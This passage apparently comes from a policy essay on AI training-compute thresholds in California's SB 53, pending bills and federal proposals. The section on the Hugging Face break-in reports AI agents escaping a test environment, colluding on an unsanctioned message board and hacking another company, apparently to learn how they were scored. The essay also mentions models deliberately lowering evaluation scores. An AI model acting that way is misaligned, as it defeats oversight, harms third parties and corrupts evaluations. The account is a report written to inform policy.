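The hardware assumptions changed too. The first guess corresponded to about 50,000 H100 chips working in 8-bit arithmetic, and the revised one to about 25,000 working in 16-bit. Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations in the same time. At 40% utilisation, either run would last about 12 weeks, so an observer could not have told them apart from the length of the run alone.

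Estimates for the largest models are less likely to fall on the wrong side of the threshold. *my picture of the present in ai*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud were plausibly the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27 operations. The guess assumes 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. If both figures are reduced in the same proportions as Nesov used for Opus, the total falls to about 2.5 × 10^26, still well above the threshold.

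### Checking compliance from outside

If Nesov is right that the Opus 4 models fall below 10^26, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high. Epoch AI's grading allows for errors that large, since even its most reliable estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3. With that margin of error, a model is confidently above 10^26 only if its estimate exceeds 3 × 10^26, and confidently below it only if its estimate is under about 3.3 × 10^25. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceed the upper limit, but those for many leading models of 2026 would fall between the two.

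For models in between, an outsider cannot reliably tell whether a company has broken the law or has no duty under it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint about OpenAI's Astra models from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Anyone can compare a promise with what a company has published, but SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments only for models above 10^26 operations. If a company replied that its model was below that threshold, a watchdog would have only estimates to dispute it.

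State officials may be little better placed to tell which models exceed the threshold. SB 53 does not require a model's transparency report to give its training compute, whereas a provider in the EU must include the estimated total in its notification to the Commission. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. To verify that a model is above or below 10^26 operations, officials would first need its training compute, which the state does not routinely receive.

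The same uncertainty affects proposals for international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for these proposals, because a country or company could train a powerful model on a cluster too small to attract attention. The 25,000 chips in Nesov's revised estimate have a combined peak speed of 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the speed at which Executive Order 14110 would have required a cluster's owner to report it.

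Nesov is less pessimistic, arguing that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and that those abilities may first appear in the largest models. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take about 10^26. This argument is reasonable for now, but it relies on a guess about Fable's compute that could be as wrong as the one about Opus. Another threefold improvement would also lower the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^25.

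### The Hugging Face break-in

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

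OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although SB 53 did not require it to. The state said that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Reporting threshold" is ambiguous. A developer must report an event only if it involves a model above 10^26 operations and fits the definition of a critical safety incident, so the event could have failed either condition.

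SB 53 defines four types of critical safety incident. The table applies each to the break-in, assuming the models were above the compute threshold.

| Type of incident | What else the law requires | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Does not fit |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Does not fit |
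| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguable |

The break-in resembles the second type in subject matter. SB 53 lists, as one way a catastrophe could happen, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the harm must reach the scale of a catastrophe, and there is no public report that the break-in caused harm close to that scale.

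Only the last type gives a regulator much of an argument, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and OpenAI had designed the exercise to test hacking, not whether models would deceive the company. But escaping isolation is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to find that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious official could reasonably have decided that the event did not qualify.

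The definition of an incident is therefore enough to explain why the break-in was not reportable, even if both models were far above 10^26. According to IT之家's summary, McCandlish instead said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That could be an additional reason if OpenAI's models were below the threshold. But OpenAI appears not to have published their training compute, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. On the public evidence, a lower compute threshold alone would probably not have made the break-in reportable.

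OpenAI's own request to the state also concerns the incident rules. Constantin reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The break-in would fit that description even without deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

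SB 53 can cover an unreleased model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development and internal use. It is less clear whether the law covers a model still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes after 8 × 10^25. The developer is already a frontier developer because it intends to exceed the threshold, but on a literal reading the model is not yet a frontier model, so its escape is not a critical safety incident.

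State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom should have chosen the original draft, SB 1047. That bill had the same compute threshold but defined an incident much more broadly. The definition included a covered model autonomously doing something no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The break-in would have been far more likely to qualify under that definition.

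Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. If any of the Claude models involved had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold alone would have exempted Anthropic from reporting that model's actions under SB 53, however much damage they had done.

### California's November review

Governor Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which referred to AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols. The order convened experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield, an early advocate of a national registry of large models. The California Government Operations Agency published the resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

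The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations, including broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include developers with no model above 10^26 operations, but a press summary is not a reliable guide to which companies a statute would cover.

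None of the recommendations in that list gives a compute figure. They address the gap that the break-in exposed through incident reporting and oversight during development, which fits the reading that the definition of an incident mattered more in that case than the compute threshold did. AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, would lower the threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz says AB 1 and a companion bill carry out the review's recommendations and in some places go further, so it is unclear whether the new figure came from the review or from the legislators.

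## Whether training compute tracks risk

Laws that single out models by training compute assume that the most heavily trained models are the ones most worth watching. Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of that assumption in 2024. Their case comes down to four premises:

- More training compute generally makes a model more capable.
- A more capable model has more potential to cause severe harm.
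- A developer can know the amount of compute before training ends, and outsiders can check it.
- Compute costs money, so a threshold spares small developers.

Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's policy paper of the same month is largely a shorter version of her essay.

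### Whether more compute brings more capability

Scaling laws support this premise only if the developer changes nothing but the scale, keeping the same design and algorithms and data of similar quality. That condition doesn't hold when a regulator has to compare models from different companies and different years.

Hooker gives examples of small models beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

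These comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they look, because they concern model size, while the thresholds count training operations. A small model that beats a large one may have had more training. By the parameter method, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens.

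Hooker's stronger point is that developers who remove duplicates and poor text from their training data can reach the same performance with fewer operations. She adds that small models learn common patterns early, so extra scale mostly improves performance on rare features of the data. Hooker presents this as a sign that current methods are inefficient. It could also be a reason to watch large models, since the knowledge needed to build a weapon is presumably rare in ordinary text. However, a developer with well-chosen data could teach that knowledge to a small model too.

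Reinforcement learning has done more than any leaderboard to weaken the premise that training compute tracks risk. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because scaling laws describe pretraining and partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They expected later training to improve models, but not by as much as several generations of scaling would. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. The gain requires more computation per answer.

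California counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but this only partly accounts for the ability that stage adds. If reinforcement learning makes up a third of a model's total compute, it raises the count by half, but it may improve the model as much as a far larger increase in earlier training would. Heim and Koessler argue that some of these later improvements work better on larger models. If so, compute may still indicate which of a company's models from the same period are more capable, even though a given number of operations no longer corresponds to a given level of ability.

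### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure improvements in algorithmic efficiency by asking how much compute two sets of methods need for the same performance:

efficiency gain = compute needed with the old methods ÷ compute needed with the new methods

If a developer needs 2 × 10^25 operations to match a model that would have taken 10^26 with last year's methods, training has become five times as efficient. Methods here include the choice of data as well as the algorithms.

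Everyone who has measured this finds improvement, but the estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, collects estimates for pretraining with error bars that run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

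These estimates are uncertain because companies hide their training compute and models soon reach the top scores on any given test. Many calculations also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. Ho made that assumption in an earlier paper and now accepts that correcting it could make the rate as much as nine times slower. A simpler comparison, between two OpenAI models, avoids some of these problems. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models to work out how much ability extra compute buys and puts the rate at four- to eightfold, though some of its error ranges include no gain.

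The lowest recent figure, 1.57-fold a year, comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han trained small models using combinations of publicly known model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data reduced the compute required by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would suggest. The largest run used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Patel and Han think carefully filtered data may matter less to large models because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

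The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the start.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| 5-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first Llama family | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
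| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's range | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure almost exactly three years ago. In late 2026, a developer could match what 10^26 operations achieved in 2023 with about a quarter of that compute on the slowest estimate, or a thousandth on Ho's best guess.

The estimates in the lower rows are doubtful when extended over several years. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two do not look that different as algorithms. The one-year column is safer, but most of its estimates still cut the compute required by half or more, and legislatures seldom amend a definition every year. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, whose company trained most of its 2026 models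 below the threshold, expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家.

### Improvements that only pay off at large scale

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that much of this progress is available only to developers who already have a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by rebuilding older training methods and measuring the gain from each later change. Earlier research had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold, even after adding other papers' estimates for changes they had not tested.

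Most of the missing gain seems to come from one design change. Until about 2017, language models often used a type of network called an LSTM, which a newer design has since replaced. According to Ho's reading of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, the newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extend that trend to the scale of typical notable models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, most of which depends on scale. They conclude that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones have.

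If the study's findings are right, a small laboratory cannot simply divide its compute needs by the headline rate each year, which is reassuring about models trained with 10^21 or 10^22 operations. But the estimate extrapolates by about five powers of ten from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17 operations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and does not test changes in data.

The reply is much weaker for models just below the threshold. A developer that trains with 9 × 10^25 operations gets nearly all the benefit of methods that need very large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a related example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the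 2026 methods appear a little over three times as efficient. If the company had used 10^25 operations in both years, the gain would still have been 2.5-fold. Davidson was writing about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the arithmetic also applies to a company that holds its compute steady to stay under a threshold, which would keep most of each year's progress.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that any yearly rate of gain depends on the baseline. The same series of models can show rapid gains when compared with an LSTM and none when compared with a more recent design. For a legal threshold, the sensible baseline is the methods in use when legislators chose the figure, so the 22,000-fold gain since 2012 is of little use for assessing a figure from 2023.

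### Whether more capability brings more potential for harm

More capable models may pose more risk because many useful abilities are also dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as the software's owner. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure does more damage. Heim and Koessler concede that greater capability can also reduce risk, since a more accurate and robust model fails less often, and they say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

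Training compute is a poor guide to the risk of specialised models. A model of protein sequences can be weak at almost everything else and still matter for biological weapons. Hooker uses the executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to show that a compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing any riskier than its predecessors. Galactica-120B, trained on a broader mix of data, could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the biological threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on such data. A developer could have deliberately avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

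Heim and Koessler mostly accept this and limit their argument to general-purpose models. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves the American states with no filter for biological models, because those states rely on the 10^26-operation threshold alone.

Training compute also doesn't account for safeguards. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one with safety training is much less dangerous to release. Cohere adds that risk depends on where people use a model. A language model that summarises hospital patients' notes can do much more harm when it makes mistakes than a similar one that searches a historical archive.

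Both examples show that compute cannot measure risk. They do less to weaken the premise as stated, which concerns the potential for severe harm. Because fine-tuning can easily undo safety training, the two models in Hooker's example could have nearly the same potential for harm if their developer released the weights. If the developer kept the models on its own servers and monitored how customers used them, the difference in safeguards would matter much more.

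Risk also depends on who can use a model. A moderately capable model that anyone can download may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only a few employees can use. Heim and Koessler also list as factors the number and skill of people who want to do harm, and how well society can withstand an attack. An operation count measures none of these, and tests of the model's abilities don't measure most of them either, so this objection applies to nearly any trigger based on the model alone.

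Cohere and Hooker are also concerned with harms such as bias, toxic language and false information, which occur in models far below any threshold. The two sides are partly discussing different harms. Transformer, in its 2024 defence of thresholds, accepts that they are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent. Heim and Koessler say that most rules in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute at all. Cohere's remaining complaint is that a company's safety staff may prioritise hypothetical catastrophes because the law requires it. That is a fair worry about how much a law demands, though it was easier to defend in 2024 than after the break-ins of 2026.

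### Whether anyone can know and check the total

The strongest remaining argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute in advance, though later training can make the total out of date. Tests of a model's abilities are much less dependable. According to Heim and Koessler, evaluators struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a company, or even the model itself, might deliberately lower the score.

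Outside checks have been less successful. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how SB 1047 and a rule proposed by the Commerce Department would have required data centres that rent out chips to verify the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a large model.

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when a developer rents all its computing power from one provider. If a developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among six providers, each would see 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Hooker thinks it may be infeasible to trace training that many participants carry out on their own hardware. If a company owns its chips, no outside provider can count its operations. Even a provider that can count a customer's operations may not know how many went into training and how many into running finished models.

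Transformer considers secret training runs very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive about outright fraud by large American companies, but less so about a company that resolves every doubtful counting question in its own favour, which requires no lie. Outsiders were surprised by Anthropic's disclosure, which shows how little they can check at present. A government could set up checks that give a good chance of catching a lie, but the American states have not done so.

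### Whether a threshold spares small developers

Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, which almost no start-up or university can afford. Falling chip prices alone will not quickly change this. At the rate of decline that Heim and Koessler cite, the same run would still cost about $100 million a year later.

The cost of reaching a given ability falls faster than the cost of crossing the threshold, because cheaper chips lower both costs while better methods lower only the first. If efficiency improves 2.1-fold in the year, matching what the $139 million run achieved costs about $48 million. With a tenfold improvement, the cost is about $10 million. The threshold still exempts small developers, but the models they can build under it become more capable. A small budget is a reason to keep a developer's duties light, but it becomes steadily weaker evidence that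 the developer's models are harmless.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that the growth it forecasts in the number of covered models could strain regulators as well as developers. Hooker adds that some of the burden would fall on the wrong models. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to perform as well in each of them, so a threshold may penalise developers for covering more languages.

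Transformer answers that the critics' alternative would hurt small companies more. If a law dropped compute thresholds and required regulators to judge every model by its dangerous abilities, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, and regulators would receive thousands of results for models that nobody had reason to suspect. This is the best practical argument for having some threshold that is cheap to check, whether or not it is based on compute.

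### A measure of risk or a first filter

Much of the dispute is about what a threshold is for. One claim is that compute measures risk, so a model trained with more operations is more dangerous and a law can base its safety requirements on the number of operations. A much more modest claim is that compute is an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That standard sets an acceptable level of risk, which a training compute threshold does not do. Koessler and colleagues say that training compute should serve only to identify models for further scrutiny. They would ideally base safety decisions on risk estimates, but consider those estimates too unreliable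 to use alone.

Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as an example of using a threshold as a filter. The agency begins some assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and a fuller study follows if it does. The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

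The main objections affect the two claims differently.

| Objection | Compute as a measure of risk | Compute as a first filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, access and setting change the risk | Defeats it | Little effect, since closer scrutiny can consider them |
| Some large models are weak or harmless | Defeats it | Adds cost, but the next stage can clear them |
| Researchers cannot predict which abilities appear at which scale | Defeats it | Makes it hard to choose a safe level |
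| Narrow biological models need little compute | Defeats it | Calls for a separate filter |
| Better methods reduce the compute required | Defeats any fixed scale | Defeats a level that nobody updates |
| Leading models fall below the line | Defeats it | Defeats the filter at that level |
| Outsiders cannot verify the total | Weakens it | Weakens it where developers count generously |

Hooker's essay comes close to settling that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that it lacked nuance about what thresholds are meant to do. They are right about most of her examples, because a threshold used to filter models for audit does not have to rank them correctly by risk. But Hooker also argued that as small models improve, some that deserve an audit will fall below the threshold and escape one, and that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative". This argument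 applies even when the threshold is only a filter.

A compute threshold saves effort by leaving out the models below it, so its usefulness depends on how safe it is to ignore those models. Heim and Koessler described models below the threshold as highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale harm. Transformer gave supporting evidence in 2024, noting that the leading language models until then had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. But according to Anthropic, some Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier in 2026, so a leading model will not necessarily be above that threshold.

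Models trained with more compute may still be more capable in general. Anthropic's largest models are probably its most capable and probably above the 10^26 threshold, and nobody has shown that a model trained with 10^23 operations can compete with them. The evidence is therefore strong against using 10^26 as the level for a first filter, but much weaker against filtering by compute.

### The cost of including or excluding the wrong model

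When a law covers a harmless model, the developer pays for tests and paperwork, and officials read reports they don't need. These burdens are visible, and the developer has every reason to complain about them. The EU's law lets the developer contest the classification, but the American state laws do not.

When a law leaves out a dangerous model, nobody has to test that model, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does harm. Some developers test their smaller models anyway, so the error is most serious for developers who would test only if the law required it.

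A simple calculation shows how the two errors compare. Covering a model is worthwhile if:

chance of catastrophe × share of catastrophes that scrutiny prevents × damage > cost of scrutiny

Suppose scrutiny costs $1 million per model and would prevent half of all catastrophes, and a catastrophe does $1 billion in damage, the property-damage figure in SB 53. Covering a model is then worth the cost if its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. If heavier duties raise the cost to $20 million, the chance must exceed 4%. If the law requires only a short report that costs $100,000 and is just as effective, the chance need only exceed 0.02%. Assuming equal effectiveness is generous, because a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

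These inputs are invented, and no one can say with confidence whether a particular model's chance is nearer 0.02% or 4%. The comparison still supports Heim and Koessler's proposal that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The executive order used 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting duties, and SB 1047 used the same figure for shutdown controls and outside audits, so by this reasoning at least one of the two thresholds was wrong.

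The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, 81 of which will also exceed 10^26. Examining the 84 in between at $1 million each would cost about $84 million, less than the computing for one run of 10^26 operations costs today. The extra cost would be lower for models sold in Europe, whose developers already have to assess systemic risks there. Staffing is probably a tighter limit than money, because a regulator needs people who can judge 84 risk assessments, and Hooker notes that governments are severely short of technical staff with experience of AI.

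## Proposals to lower or replace the line

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that use 10^25 operations where current state law uses 10^26. Other proposals would use the developer's spending or tests of what a model can do, or let the threshold change over time. Most of the pending bills combine these approaches.

### A lower threshold

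Anthropic began calling for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers in June 2026, then included it in a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated Anthropic's earlier Advanced AI Framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to know how it would look as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

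The draft was not strict, despite its lower threshold. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that keeps the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

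AB 1, one of the two California bills, would amend SB 53 to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and add the duties summarised in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Reportable incidents would include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would also have to accept state-assigned evaluators inside the company.

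SB 27, the other bill, uses the 10^25 figure to slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on April 1, 2027. The first caps the share of its computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI R&D, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period after a frontier model's parameters last changed. During that period the developer may train the model further, test it, use it for safety work and sell access to it, but may not use it to automate its own AI research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

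The best evidence for lowering the threshold is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of them, though 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many used far less than 10^26, so some may fall below 10^25 too. The European threshold is also 10^25, so companies that sell models in Europe already have to estimate whether their models exceed it.

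#### The objection that it would cover startups

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition to a 10^25 threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October 17 post in which he wrote that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on November 30 that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models. He argued that compliance costs could favor well-funded laboratories over smaller ones.

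Anthropic's disclosure four days later made the comparison with 10^27 look weaker. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is only nine times the proposed threshold, and some models of that size or smaller were at the frontier in 2026. Sacks's figure may still be right for the very largest models.

His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because training may get cheaper. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million now, and would cost about $3.5 million in 2030 if the number of operations per dollar doubled every two years. Fixed costs also add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller project. A $1 million risk assessment would add about 7% to the computing bill for a run of 10^25 operations, but only 0.7% for a run of 10^26.

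AB 1's spending test partly addresses this. A startup that trains one model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, for about $17 million, and spends $30 million a year on R&D would not have to host an evaluator. It would still have to report incidents and apparently assess its model for catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, who supports both California bills, argues that their meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading laboratories and put those companies at a disadvantage. His argument holds for SB 27's limits, but less well for AB 1's basic duties.

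#### The objection that developers could work below it

Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think SB 27's threshold of 10^25 operations is too high for the bill's purpose. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The waiting period and the cap apply only to models above the threshold, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues believe algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a newly trained model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

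How soon that happens depends on the rate of improvement and the size of the older model. The table shows how long a developer must wait before new methods let 9 × 10^24 operations match an older model, for three of the yearly efficiency gains given earlier for algorithms.

| Yearly efficiency gain | To match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 | To match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
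| 2.1-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

The exemption defeats a six-month wait only when the gain is near the top of the range and the older model is not among the largest. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up the research, which could make the bottom row realistic. Distillation would also help a small model catch up, although the bill seems to rule out using a new frontier model as the teacher until that model's waiting period ends.

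Sacks and the AI Futures Project could both be right. As chips get cheaper, more startups cross 10^25 operations, and as algorithms improve, the leading developers can do more below that level. A fixed threshold there would therefore cover more and more ordinary companies and a shrinking share of the models its supporters worry about.

### A test of the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies instead of models. It suggests using a developer's total yearly spending on AI R&D as the trigger, with $1 billion as an example. Many of the risks it discusses come from how a company operates, including how it protects its models' parameters from theft, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its staff can raise concerns. A rule for individual models handles these risks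 poorly, because a company can have weak security whether its latest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

A spending test also works better when developers change their methods. A company that moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or trains ten specialists and merges them, still spends the money. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, enough for seven runs at the current American threshold or many smaller experiments. A spending test also covers laboratories funded by investors rather than revenue, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

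Each of the main pending bills applies only to developers that have trained, or at least started training, a model above a compute threshold, and then uses financial criteria to decide which duties apply.

| Bill and category | Compute threshold | Money test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1, large developer | 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D | State-assigned evaluators |
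| SB 27, very large developer | 10^25 | More than $1 billion in 12 months on frontier AI R&D | R&D cap and waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

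The compute requirement brings back the problem that a spending test is supposed to solve. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 counts only R&D spending on models above 10^25 operations toward its $1 billion threshold. A company that spends $3 billion on AI research, $2.2 billion of it on models below 10^25, would have only $800 million counted and would not be a very large frontier developer. A company could therefore fall below the threshold by reorganising its experiments, without cutting its budget.

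The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts AI spending much more broadly, including money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, with no minimum model size. But it also requires revenue, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion over three years and earns $40 million is not even a "large" developer under the bill, however powerful its model.

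A pure spending test would avoid both gaps, but spending is only a rough guide to danger. The test would cover a company that spends heavily on mediocre models and miss a small team that develops a dangerous capability cheaply, perhaps by fine-tuning an open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes most sense if the worst risks arise first at the richest companies. Companies would also argue about which salaries and chips count as AI research spending, and a large company could pay a startup to do the research. Lifland and colleagues note that under SB 27 a startup could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and they worry that the results would get back to the developer.

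A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several criteria besides training compute. It lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI R&D, more than 500 employees in AI work, training runs above 10^26 operations, and a requirement about the abilities of the company's systems. A long list is harder to evade, but each criterion needs its own definition and evidence.

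### A test of what the model can do

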